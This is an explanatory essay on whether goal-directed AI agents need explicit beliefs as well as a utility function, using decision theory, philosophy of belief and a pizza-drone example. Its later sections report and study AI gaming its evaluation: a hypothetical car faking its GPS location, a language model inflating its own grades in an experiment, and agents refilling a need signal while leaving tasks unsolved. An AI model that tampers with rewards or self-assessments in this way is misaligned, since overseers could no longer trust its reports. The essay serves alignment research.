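# Whether goal-directed AI agents need explicit beliefs in addition to a utility function

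## What are the beliefs and the utility function of an agent?

In artificial intelligence and economics, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. A *utility function* assigns each possible outcome a number for how good it is to the agent. A *belief* is the agent's estimate of how the world is or of what an action will lead to, usually expressed as a probability. Standard accounts of rational action give an agent both. *Agent*, by Kaj_Sotala, Alex_Altair and Ruby on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, gives a typical definition. It describes a rational agent as one that has a utility function, forms beliefs about its environment, evaluates the consequences of its possible actions and takes the one that maximises its utility. It is less clear whether an artificial agent needs separate beliefs, since some working systems steer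 reliably towards a goal without any component that anyone would label "beliefs". The answer matters to engineers who design agents and to people who want to know what an agent is doing and why.

The division of an agent into beliefs and a utility function comes from how we ordinarily talk about people. We might say that a woman took an umbrella because she thought it would rain and wanted to stay dry. Neither the belief nor the desire explains the action alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) points out that someone who expects rain will take an umbrella only if she also thinks that umbrellas keep the water off and would rather not get wet. Beliefs and desires also differ when the world doesn't match them. If she believes it will rain and it stays dry, she has made a mistake, but a farmer who wants rain and gets none has not. Philosophers call this a difference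 in "direction of fit", meaning that beliefs ought to match the world and desires need not.

Decision theory puts numbers on the same story. It distinguishes *acts*, which the agent can choose, from *states*, which are outside her control, and *outcomes*, which result from the two together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through the umbrella case with these figures:

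| | It rains (probability 0.6) | It does not rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: utility 5 | dry but encumbered: utility 5 |
| Leave the umbrella | wet: utility 0 | dry and free: utility 10 |

The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities it might bring, with each weighted by its probability:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{s} P(s)\, U(\text{outcome of } A \text{ in state } s)$$

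Suppose an agent believes the chance of rain is 0.6 and assigns a utility of 5 to carrying an umbrella, 0 to being caught in the rain without one, and 10 to a dry day without one. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If a new forecast cuts the chance of rain to 0.4, leaving it has an expected utility of 6, so she should leave it, although her utilities have not changed. The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If the utilities were 4, 2 and 8 instead of 5, 0 and 10, the outcomes would be ranked the same, but under the original forecast leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4.

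In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an agent's utilities cover everything that motivates her, from bodily cravings to moral principles, so a high utility need not mean selfish pleasure. Her probabilities are *credences*, or degrees of confidence. One common way to determine a credence is by betting. Someone who would pay at most 75 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if the restaurant is open has a credence of 0.75 that it is open.

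### A delivery drone

In *Math for AI Safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) uses the example of a drone that delivers pizza. With a few added details, this example can illustrate the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose the drone can fly in four directions or lower the box. The state of the world includes the drone's position and its battery charge. The drone has no direct access to its position, only to camera images of roofs and street signs.

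A *world model* predicts what follows from each action in each state. For example, the drone's world model might predict that flying north from the depot leads over the river and uses a certain amount of charge. Levine's version also includes a rule for what the camera is likely to show in each state. The drone's estimate of its current location is separate from the world model, because the estimate changes with every image while the world model can stay the same. *Knowledge and Acting*, a section of an AI textbook, similarly distinguishes an agent's long-term knowledge from its short-term belief state. The world model and the location estimate are both beliefs in the broad sense used in the opening definition.

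The drone's utility function might give 10 to a flight that ends with a hot pizza on the right doorstep, 4 if the pizza is cold, and −1,000 if the box lands on a pedestrian. Utility is easily confused with *reward*, the number that a learning system receives at each step and is trained to accumulate. The drone might receive 10 points on delivery and lose a small amount for every second in the air. Levine warns that after training, a system often does not pursue the reward it was trained on, especially in surroundings unlike those it was trained in.

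A *policy* is a rule that maps what the drone has observed, and its delivery address if it has one, to an action. *Planning* is one way to choose the action. The drone uses its world model to predict the flight along several possible routes, scores each prediction with the utility function, and takes the first step of the best route. Another drone could skip these steps and follow a table, learned by trial and error, with entries such as "if the water tower is ahead, turn left". This drone also has a policy, and the two might fly identically over familiar streets. Researchers call the planner *model-based* and the drone with the table *model-free*.

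Levine uses the example to make a point about safety, that the same drone could deliver a pizza or drop a bomb depending on its goal. But a harmless goal does not make the drone safe. If its map marks a stretch of highway as the customer's address, it will set the pizza down in traffic, and improving the utility function would not fix that. In the planning drone, an engineer can correct the map. The other drone has no map, only a table entry that makes it lower the box at a certain spot, and an engineer cannot tell from the entry whether the drone has the wrong goal or the wrong belief about where the customer lives.

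### Three questions in one

People who disagree about whether the drone with the table has beliefs are often answering different questions. One question is whether an observer has to credit the drone with beliefs to explain or predict its flights. Another is whether the drone's behaviour must depend on facts about the city, so that it would fail if those facts were different. The third is whether some distinct part of the drone must hold this information, where an engineer could read it, change it and use it for another delivery.

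A description of an agent in terms of beliefs can be accurate even if no process inside the agent matches it. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* stresses that the rule of maximising expected utility specifies which acts to choose, but not how the agent arrives at them. For example, most people brush their teeth out of habit, without calculating probabilities. A decision theorist can still describe them as maximising expected utility, and the habit may be a reliable way of doing so that takes little effort.

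Something can also carry information without stating it explicitly. In *Inexplicit Information*, the philosopher Robert Cummins (1986) imagines directions to his house that use only left turns, right turns and counts of intersections and houses. Anyone who follows them arrives at his door, and they would be wrong if they led anywhere else, so in some sense they carry the information that he lives there. Yet no line of the directions gives the location, because much of the information is in the layout of the streets. Given a second set of directions to his friend Paul's house, a reader could not tell whether the two men live in the same place without walking both routes or tracing them on a map. Similarly, Levine describes recent theorems that recover a model of the environment from a competent agent's choices, and notes that they leave open how, or whether, the agent represents that model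 internally.

Storing beliefs also takes memory. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* considers a robot with credences and utilities for just 50 logically independent propositions. These can be true or false together in 2<sup>50</sup> ways, about 1.1 quadrillion, and no designer would build a robot that stored a probability and a utility for each. A robot unsure of its distance from the next charging station can instead store a mean and a variance and derive the probability of any particular distance when it needs one. So even an agent that clearly stores its beliefs will hold most of them only in compressed form. *Knowledge and Acting* nevertheless states that an intelligent agent "requires some internal representation of its belief state", citing the experience of people who study and build such agents. That experience is good evidence about what has worked, but it does not show that nothing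 else could.

### The chess program and its queen

The best-known example of information without storage comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The designer of one chess program complained about a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to know, since an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But the rival program contained no statement that the queen should come out early, or anything equivalent.

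Cummins describes several ways this could happen. Suppose the program considers its least valuable pieces first and turns to the queen only if no other move scores well. Suppose also that its scoring favours aggressive moves, because the programmer was thinking of the later stages of the game. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the search keeps reaching the queen too soon. Alternatively, the program might use weak tactics for controlling the centre of the board, which good opponents frustrate in similar ways each time, until only the queen can protect the knights. In that case, the tendency depends as much on the opponents as on the program.

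Cummins also considers a program that does contain the instruction to bring the queen out early, and argues that even this would not be a belief. The program executes the instruction but cannot use it as a premise in reasoning or weigh it against evidence. In this respect the instruction is like a rubber band's tendency to stretch when pulled. Cummins considers the program's record of where the pieces stand much closer to a belief proper, because the program builds that record as it runs, consults it and revises it after each move.

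His other example shows why the difference matters for goals. A novice with a dead toaster knows that appliances do not start when unplugged, and infers that she should check the plug. A repair program may follow the rule "if the appliance doesn't start, find out whether it is plugged in". Both check the plug, but the novice could also use what she knows to stop a child from switching the toaster on, by unplugging it. The rule can't be used for that because the goal of getting the appliance to start is built into it.

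An *explicit belief* is one held in an identifiable part of the agent that can be read, changed and reused for different goals. An *implicit belief* is information that the agent's behaviour depends on but that no separate part holds. Philosophers often use "implicit" in a weaker sense. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a person who has stored the fact that there are eight planets implicitly believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on, because she can derive these at once. The chess program that gets its queen out early is a harder case, because it stores nothing from which "I should get my queen out early" quickly follows. That thought may not be purely a belief either, since it combines an estimate of what early queen moves lead to with the aim of winning.

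### Inner representation or pattern of behaviour

Whether the chess program really had a belief about its queen depends on what counts as having one. According to *representationalism*, which the encyclopedia describes as the majority view among philosophers of mind, a central case of believing involves an inner representation with the content of the belief. The believer must also be able to use that representation in reasoning and in choosing how to achieve her goals. Jerry Fodor held that these representations are sentences in an inner "language of thought". Others compare them to maps, where moving one mountain changes its distance from everything else at once.

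The main alternative explains belief primarily through patterns of behaviour. In the encyclopedia's example, an alien named Rudolfo steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, football fan and Democratic Party activist. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody knows what is going on in his head. *Dispositionalists* hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in such ways. *Interpretationists* emphasise how an observer could interpret the behaviour.

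Dennett is the best-known interpretationist. His *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the *physical stance*, one traces the electrical events in the machine. From the *design stance*, one follows the program and assumes that it runs properly. From the *intentional stance*, one attributes information and goals to the machine and works out what it would be rational to do. Dennett thought only the intentional stance was practical for the best chess computers of the day. This stance requires attributing both beliefs and desires. For example, if a mouse sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another, an observer can predict where it will run only by supposing both that it has noticed them and that it wants to eat and to stay alive.

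A decade later, *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) made this a theory of belief itself. On this theory, a believer is a system whose behaviour an observer can predict reliably, and in great variety, from the intentional stance. An obvious objection is that everything would then count as a believer. A lectern, for example, behaves just as it would if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Dennett replies that ascribing this belief and desire doesn't help the observer predict anything, since everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put. He also denies that belief depends only on the observer, because people can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it then predicts is an objective fact.

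Thermostats are a harder case. Dennett accepted that a thermostat has minimal belief-like states, and that it differs from a person only in degree, though enormously. Readers who find this too generous can adopt what *AI Wellbeing* (2025) calls supplemented interpretationism, on which being interpretable as a believer is enough only if certain background conditions also hold. The queen example is a problem for representationalists too. If they allow that a system can believe something merely because it behaves in a belief-like way, their position risks collapsing into its rivals, as the encyclopedia observes.

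The two camps disagree less about the facts than this may suggest. Dennett thought some version of the language of thought would probably turn out to be correct, because it is hard to see how else a finite brain could cope with so many situations. But he complained that people conflated the claim that behaviour shows the pattern with the claim that a matching pattern inside the head produces it. Both claims are empirical, and one can be sure of the first while doubting the second.

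Whether an AI system counts as having beliefs can depend on the theory of belief. *AI Wellbeing* concludes that language agents (programs that use a language model to decide what to do) have beliefs and desires on all viable interpretationist theories and all viable "narrow" dispositionalist ones. This conclusion doesn't cover the broader dispositionalist theories described in the encyclopedia, on which believing also involves dispositions to private experiences such as feeling surprised. A representationalist would first have to examine the system's internal representations. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) reports the objection that a language model may answer the same question differently for different users, which would be odd if the answers came from a stable belief. It treats the question as largely empirical. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, think that if the internal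 representations of language models prove complex enough, the models might count as believers on more theories than older machines did.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) avoids part of the dispute by speaking of an AI system's "models" and "goals", words that do not imply a mind. He is willing to say that a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. Models still differ from goals. An AI system might represent a war as having broken out, or it might have a war as its goal, and an engineer who finds only that the concept of war is active inside the system cannot yet tell which.

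## Does a utility function by itself determine what an agent does?

An engineer who finds a complete utility function inside an AI system may still be unable to predict what the system will do. If the function ranks outcomes, it doesn't select an action until something links actions to outcomes. If it ranks actions or whole policies, it does select one, but whoever worked out the ranking needed information about the world.

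### Utility over outcomes

Recall Levine's pizza drone, whose map may mark a stretch of highway as the customer's address. Suppose that delivering the pizza is worth 1, setting it down in traffic is worth −10, and flying home with it is worth 0. These numbers alone do not settle whether the drone should fly to the marked address. That also depends on the probability *p* that the map is right:

$$EU(\text{deliver}) = p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-10) = 11p - 10, \qquad EU(\text{fly home}) = 0$$

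The drone should deliver only if *p* is greater than 10/11, or about 0.91. A drone that is 0.95 confident that its map is correct expects a utility of 0.45 from delivering, so it delivers. Another drone with the same utility function but only 0.85 confidence in its map expects −0.65 from delivering, so it flies home.

The calculation also relies on beliefs that do not appear in it as numbers: that a correct map leads to the customer's door, that a wrong one leads to the highway, and that turning back leads home. A drone that was certain of its map would still need these beliefs. So would a drone that ignored probabilities and always took the action with the least bad worst case. It would fly home here, but only because it knew that a drop in traffic was possible. If the drone preferred even a drop in traffic to flying home, it could ignore *p*, because going to the marked address would be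 better either way, but it would still have to know where each action led.

In formal definitions of an AI agent, too, a utility function alone does not determine what the agent does. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) introduces utility maximisation through an imagined system called Omniscience, which maximises the sum of its future profits, giving less weight to later ones. The book acknowledges that this sum uses predicted profits without explaining how the system predicts them. It then replaces profit with the utility of an *interaction history*, the record of everything the agent has observed and done. To choose an action, the agent must evaluate all the histories that could follow. The utility function scores these histories, but the agent also needs to know how likely each one is.

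### Utility over actions and policies

Now suppose that the drone's utility function applies to actions. It gives 0.45 to flying to the marked address and 0 to flying home, and the drone takes the action with the higher number. This function does determine what the drone does, and the drone never uses a probability. But the 0.45 came from combining the values of the outcomes with a 0.95 chance that the map was right. If the map turns out to be right only 85% of the time, someone has to replace 0.45 with −0.65, even though the values of a delivery and an accident haven't changed. No one can recover the 0.95 from the 0.45 alone, because a 0.9 chance of success and a penalty of 4.5 for failure would give the same number.

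Many ordinary desires also depend on beliefs in this way. *Utility*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives the example of someone who wants a hammer because she believes it will let her hang up a picture. If she learned that the wall was concrete, she might stop wanting the hammer but still want the picture up just as much. Richard Jeffrey built a decision theory around values of this kind, which he assigned to acts and states as well as outcomes.

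A ranking of policies contains even more information about the world. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), a survey of planning methods, defines the expected value of a policy π by averaging over the histories *h* that it might produce:

$$EV(\pi) = \sum_h \Pr(h \mid \pi)\, V(h)$$

Here *V*(*h*) is the value of a history, and Pr(*h* | π) is its probability if the agent follows π. That probability depends on where the agent starts and how the world responds to it. An agent with a finished list of policy values could adopt the policy with the highest value, but writing the list would be hard without a model. A drone with five possible actions at each of 20 locations has 5<sup>20</sup> policies, about 95 trillion, even if it always does the same thing at the same location.

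### What the representation theorems assume

Economists and philosophers often justify talk of utility functions with a *representation theorem*, a proof that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known one in 1944. It concerns preferences between *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over outcomes. For example, a 95% chance of a delivery and a 5% chance of a drop in traffic is a lottery. Levine states the theorem with four axioms:

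- *Completeness*: the agent can compare any two lotteries, and either prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes *L* at least as much as *M*, and *M* at least as much as *N*, then it likes *L* at least as much as *N*.
- *Continuity*: small changes in probability do not abruptly reverse a preference.
- *Independence*: mixing *L* and *M* with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the agent prefers.

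If the agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function *u* on outcomes such that the agent likes *L* at least as much as *M* exactly when

$$\sum_{\omega} L(\omega)\,u(\omega) \;\ge\; \sum_{\omega} M(\omega)\,u(\omega)$$

where *L*(ω) is the probability that lottery *L* gives to outcome ω. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

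*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains how to measure utilities. We first assign a utility of 0 to one outcome, say a drop into traffic, and 1 to another, say a delivery. We then offer the drone a choice between flying home for certain and a lottery between the other two outcomes, and adjust the chance of a delivery until the drone is indifferent. Our drone would be indifferent at 10/11, so flying home has a utility of 10/11 on this scale. (Adding 10 to the original utilities and dividing by 11 gives the same result.) This method reverses the earlier calculation by deriving utilities from choices and known probabilities.

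Johanna Thoma points out in *Decision Theory* that the probabilities can be objective chances or the agent's own degrees of belief, but that anyone applying the theorem must already have them. The theorem therefore cannot show that an agent could manage without beliefs, because it applies only after the drone has worked out which lottery each flight amounts to.

Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem starts from an agent's preferences between acts, without assuming any probabilities. An act is a function that gives an outcome for each state of the world. If the agent's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, they determine both a probability for each set of states and a utility for each outcome, and the agent prefers whichever act has the higher expected utility. One of the axioms, the *sure-thing principle*, is similar to independence. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, those states should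 make no difference to which act the agent prefers.

It may seem surprising that one set of preferences could reveal two unknown quantities. Frank Ramsey had shown how in 1926, by a simpler method that *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works through. Find something the agent doesn't care about in itself, such as whether the number of stars is even. Suppose the agent prefers prize *a* to prize *b*, but is indifferent between "*a* if even, *b* if odd" and "*b* if even, *a* if odd". Then it must consider even and odd equally likely. Gambles on the stars now work like coin tosses, and can be used to measure the utilities of other prizes. Finally, suppose the agent is indifferent between *a* for certain and a gamble that gives *b* if *X* is true and *c* if it is false. Its credence in *X* must then be

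$$Cr(X) = \frac{U(a)-U(c)}{U(b)-U(c)}$$

For a drone that is indifferent between flying home and trying the marked address, this gives (0 + 10)/(1 + 10), or 10/11 again.

Savage's result is stronger than von Neumann and Morgenstern's, but it needs strong assumptions. He took the sets of states and outcomes as given, and assumed that an act and a state together determine the outcome. Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021), in *Language-based Decisions*, ask where these sets come from, and propose constructing both, along with the probabilities and utilities, from descriptions of actions in a simple language. Thoma thinks Savage's most controversial assumption is that every outcome has a *constant act* that produces it in every state, such as an act that makes her very happy even if the apocalypse comes tomorrow. The drone would need preferences about a flight that delivers the pizza to the right door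 whether or not its map is right, although no such flight is available. Savage's probabilities are also unique only if we assume that an outcome is worth the same in every state.

Even granting all this, Savage's theorem yields both a probability function and a utility function, and the utility function alone would not reproduce the agent's preferences. In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Kenny Easwaran (2014) contrasts a "naive" reading of decision theory, on which an agent starts with probabilities and utilities and works out what to prefer, with the orthodox reading, on which preferences come first and probabilities and utilities are mathematical constructs. On the orthodox reading, a utility function can't make an agent act as it does, because it only summarises the agent's preferences. Easwaran defends a version of the naive view, which seems right for a drone whose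 programmers wrote a utility function and a planner into its code. If a drone instead follows a learned table, it has no such function, and any utility function an observer derives from its choices is a summary of them.

### Every policy maximises some utility function

If a utility function can rank entire histories, including the agent's own actions, then there is one for every possible policy. Take any policy π that always prescribes a definite action, and define

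$$u_\pi(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ prescribes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Consider a utility function that gives 1 to an agent that always follows a policy π and 0 to an agent that ever departs from it. Following π guarantees the maximum utility. For example, a drone that circles the depot until its battery dies perfectly maximises the utility function that gives 1 for doing so. This function determines the drone's behaviour without any beliefs about the city, because the drone gets its 1 however the world responds. But the function only restates the policy, so nobody could write it down without first knowing what the drone was going to do.

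*Utility* makes the same point about people, that no pattern of behaviour can by itself violate expected utility maximisation, because the person might want to behave that way. For example, Emily won't pay £70 for a concert ticket, but she buys one from a neighbour for £50 and then refuses to sell it for £70. Many social scientists would call this a violation, but by then Emily has made plans and is looking forward to the concert, so giving up the ticket can be worse for her than never having had one. Evidence about what people believe and want can still show that they have chosen badly. Players at the world chess tournament, for instance, presumably want to win and know where the pieces are, so a blunder there is evidence of a bad choice.

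In AI safety, one line of thought about advanced AI starts from *coherence arguments*, which hold that an agent whose preferences break the axioms will do worse by its own standards. The usual example is an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and pays a penny for each swap until it is back where it started. (*Risk*, another chapter of the same textbook, notes that an agent that foresaw the whole series of offers would stop early, but that a different series would still cost it a penny it could have kept.) Some people concluded that a sufficiently capable AI would maximise a utility function, and would therefore be *goal-directed*, consistently doing whatever makes certain outcomes more likely. Rohin Shah objected that maximising a utility function does not imply being goal-directed. If even the circling drone maximises a utility function, then we cannot tell whether an AI is pursuing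 a goal from the fact that it maximises one too.

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function, but argues that coherence still pushes agents towards pursuing goals. Levine describes one possible mechanism, in which competition weeds out agents that others can exploit. This is compatible with Shah's objection, which is about what the theorems prove. Which agents survive competition is a separate question that requires evidence about the world they compete in.

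Saying that an agent has a utility function is informative only if we restrict what the function can rank. Thoma illustrates the problem with a cycle in which *a* is worse than *b*, *b* is worse than *c*, and *c* is worse than *a*. The cycle disappears if "*a* when the alternative is *b*" and "*a* when the alternative is *c*" count as different outcomes. John Broome would allow this distinction only if it is not irrational to prefer one of the two to the other. Philip Pettit would allow it only if they differ in some quality that the agent cares about.

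A natural restriction in AI is to let rewards depend only on the state of the world. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that, under this restriction, some sets of policies cannot be the optimal set for any reward function. For example, the drone might be able to reach either a park or a school from each of two junctions. If every optimal policy went to the park from one junction and to the school from the other, arriving at the park would have to be worth both more and less than arriving at the school. Any single policy can still be optimal, because a reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal.

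Describing outcomes in more detail also creates a problem for the theorems. *Risk* gives the example of a mother who would rather toss a coin for a treat than choose which of her children, Abbie or Ben, gets it, because the coin is fairer. Her preference fits expected utility only if the outcomes include how the child came to get the treat. But von Neumann's method would then require her to consider a lottery between "Abbie gets it, and not by chance" and "Ben gets it, and not by chance", which is a contradiction.

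Any policy maximises some utility function, but a given utility function may have no best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives an example for AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power. The agent should take a certain action eventually, but it is always better to take it one step later, so every policy can be improved on. The paper avoids such cases by requiring the utility function to be *continuous*, which means roughly that two histories must have nearly equal utility if they are identical for long enough. The example fails this requirement because waiting for ever has much lower utility than waiting a million steps and then acting, even though the two histories are identical until the millionth step.

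### Why a reward function seems to be enough

An agent trained by reinforcement learning needs information from its environment as well as a utility function. Engineers can write a reward function and train a drone to deliver pizzas, often without giving it any model of the city, because the drone learns from the results of its flights. Suppose the reward is 1 for a delivery, −10 for a drop in traffic and 0 for returning home. If the drone tries the marked addresses on 1,000 training flights, and 950 end at the right door and 50 on a highway, its average reward for trying is 0.45. A drone that learns this average will deliver, just like the planning drone that gave its map a probability of 0.95. In a city where only 850 flights succeed, the average is −0.65, and a drone trained with the same reward function learns to go home.

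The city therefore replaces the beliefs in the earlier calculation, because the drone can act there and observe the results. If the drone trains in a simulator, the engineers have written those results into the simulator's code, so there is a world model outside the drone. The result of training can be quite compact. According to *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, an agent that can observe the full state of the world, and whose total score is built up step by step, loses nothing by choosing its actions based only on the current state and the time. Such a drone does not need to remember how it reached that state or predict anything as it flies.

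Once training is over, the engineers could delete the reward function and the trained drone would fly exactly as before. If they raised the penalty for a drop in traffic from 10 to 30, a planning drone with 0.95 confidence in its map would turn back on its next flight, because the expected utility of delivering would fall to −0.55. The trained drone would keep delivering until it had been through enough new flights and penalties to change the average.

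## Can a goal be stated without a model of the world it concerns?

An agent needs information about the world to predict what its actions will lead to, and it may also need some to judge how good the result was. Suppose again that the pizza drone's utility function gives 1 to a delivery and −10 to a drop in traffic. When the drone lowers the box, it receives only a camera image. An engineer could apply the utility function to the image or to the place where the box landed. Scoring the image requires no model of the city, but the drone can then get a high score by tampering with its camera. That loophole disappears if the utility function scores the real location, but then the box's location must be inferred from the images before the utility can be computed.

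### Utility over observations

Suppose a drone's utility function gives 1 whenever its camera shows a pizza box on a doorstep with the right number. The drone could score 1 without flying anywhere by hanging a photograph of such a doorstep in front of its lens. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. Researchers call this *wireheading*, after experiments in which rats neglected food to stimulate an electrode in their brains.

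Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove that under certain conditions tampering is always the best choice. They assume that the reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on observations, that honest work earns at most *r* < 1 on average, and that the agent can always tamper and earn 1. Suppose the agent also discounts each later reward by a factor γ per step. Tampering for ever is then worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). An agent that first works honestly for one step earns at most *r* on that step and γ/(1 − γ) afterwards. The advantage of tampering is therefore at least

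$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r > 0$$

If 95% of the drone's flights succeed, it gains at least 0.05 by using the photograph instead of flying. This gain shrinks as the success rate rises, but disappears only at 100%.

The proof shows which action scores best, but a trained system might never discover that action. To test this, Africa and Ting trained two small language models to do short tasks and grade their own answers. When one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, was rewarded according to its own grades for summarising news articles, its reward rose to about 0.95, but an outside measure scored the summaries at about 0.05. When the outside measure set the reward, the summaries scored about 0.20. Some of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, since the self-grades for summaries were too high by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they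 had no effect on it.

Agents can also learn to tamper when it is not the best choice. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested agents that could refill a signal representing how far their needs were met. The reward from the signal was capped, and solving the task was the better choice at every setting checked. In both tasks, the agents still ended with their needs relieved and the task unsolved. A modest penalty for refilling the signal fixed the problem.

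In principle, a utility function over observations and actions could avoid tampering entirely. As *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* points out, it could assign high utility only if the drone had followed some fixed policy that does the task reliably. But like the utility function for circling the depot, it would only restate a policy, which an engineer could usually program into the drone directly.

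### Utility over a learned model

People often judge how things are going without looking. Bill Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, uses his dogs as an example. They are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen because he can't hear them, and he counts them as reasonably happy. He cares about how the dogs really are, so he has a reason to avoid anything that would give him a false picture of them. Hibbard proposes to build AI agents the same way. The agent first learns a model of its environment, and then computes utility from the model's hidden states instead of from its observations:

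$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

Here *h* is the history of actions and observations, *q* is the learned model, and *z* is one possible sequence of hidden states. If, given the drone's images, there is a 0.98 chance that the box is on the right doorstep and a 0.02 chance that it is in traffic, the utility of that history is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−10) = 0.78. So the agent uses probabilities to evaluate what has already happened, as well as to predict what will happen next.

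Hibbard gives two examples in which such an agent does not tamper with its sensors. In the simpler one, a hidden switch keeps its position for four steps and then moves to a random position. The agent scores 1 whenever its last guess matches the switch. If it watches the switch, it can be right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it feeds itself false readings, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5. The function rewards correct guesses about the switch, so the agent does best by observing it accurately.

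The examples do not prove that every agent of this kind will behave well. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model would no longer put a higher value on continued observation. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that some utility functions over states directly assign high utility to self-delusion. For example, a drone might assign high utility to the state in which its camera shows a doorstep. Errors in the model also cause errors in the utility function, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges.

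The engineer also has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. In Hibbard's other example, the agent has to match "the environment variable that is not observed". The learned model contains exactly one such variable, but if it had contained none, or two, the utility function would have been undefined. A real engineer might write "1 when John Smith is healthy" and supply photographs and an address, hoping that the agent's model will come to include John Smith and his health. Hibbard concludes that this can work in the physical world, which designers know a good deal about, but not in an environment they know nothing about. He thinks observation-based goals have the same problem, because anyone who relies on a reward signal assumes that it accurately indicates what the agent should do.

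### The pointers problem

The John Smith example assumes that the agent's model will contain whatever the engineer had in mind. John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that the difficulty of ensuring this is a central obstacle to building AI that does what people want. He says people mostly value *latent variables*, things they infer rather than observe directly, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. A person can want someone who went missing ten years ago to be living a happy life, even if she never finds out whether he is, and merely believing it would not satisfy her.

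An AI that learned her values from her reactions could easily miss this difference. Wentworth imagines one that asks people to rank pictures of possible worlds. People give low ranks to worlds with mass graves in the news but don't notice killings that the pictures leave out. The AI may conclude that people want atrocities to stay out of the news.

It can be hard to say what it would mean for an AI to pursue what people really value, instead of their estimates of it, when their values concern things that don't exist. Some people value the happiness of ghosts, and if there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would count as making them happy. Similarly, a customer might want a drone to leave her pizza with the caretaker of her building when the building has no caretaker. If the drone plans with her model of the building, it will search for somebody who doesn't exist. If it uses its own more accurate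 model, that model will contain no caretaker for her goal to refer to. The *pointers problem* is to work out which things in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" should mean.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, later proved when one kind of translation is guaranteed. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about two observable things, and each uses a hidden variable that fully explains how the two things are related. The first agent can be sure that its hidden variable is a function of the second agent's, whatever the second agent's is, only if it could work out its own variable from either observable thing alone. Temperature in a gas at equilibrium is an example. We can work out the temperature from either of two distant regions, and once we know it, the details of one region don't help us predict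 the other. A version of the theorem also holds when these conditions are only approximately true.

This gives some reason to think that different minds can share concepts such as temperature. But some sets of observations have no variable that meets the conditions. A stranger's happiness may not meet them, since a single smile or remark often isn't enough to tell whether she is happy. The theorem also assumes that the agents already agree in their predictions, which the customer and the drone do not.

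### When the world model changes

The same problem can arise within a single agent if it replaces its world model. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*. An agent's *ontology* is the set of things and states that its model allows for. For example, an agent that learned classical physics might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all, its goal no longer has a clear meaning.

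In a smaller case from De Blanc, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand on the rightmost one. It can see when it is at either end, but the squares in between look alike. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. Its utility function is defined only over the four squares in its old model, so strictly speaking none of the five squares in the new model has a utility.

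His solution is to translate each new square into the old squares, and let it inherit their utility. A computer program searches for translations in both directions that let each model reproduce the other's predictions, both of how the agent moves and of what it sees. The best result was:

| New square | Old square it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
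| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The right-hand end therefore keeps its utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, as most people would expect. But if the goal had been to stand on old square 2, new square 2 would have a utility of 1 and new square 3 about 0.5. That may be the right utility for the middle square, but we can't tell from either model, because both only describe how the corridor works. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models.

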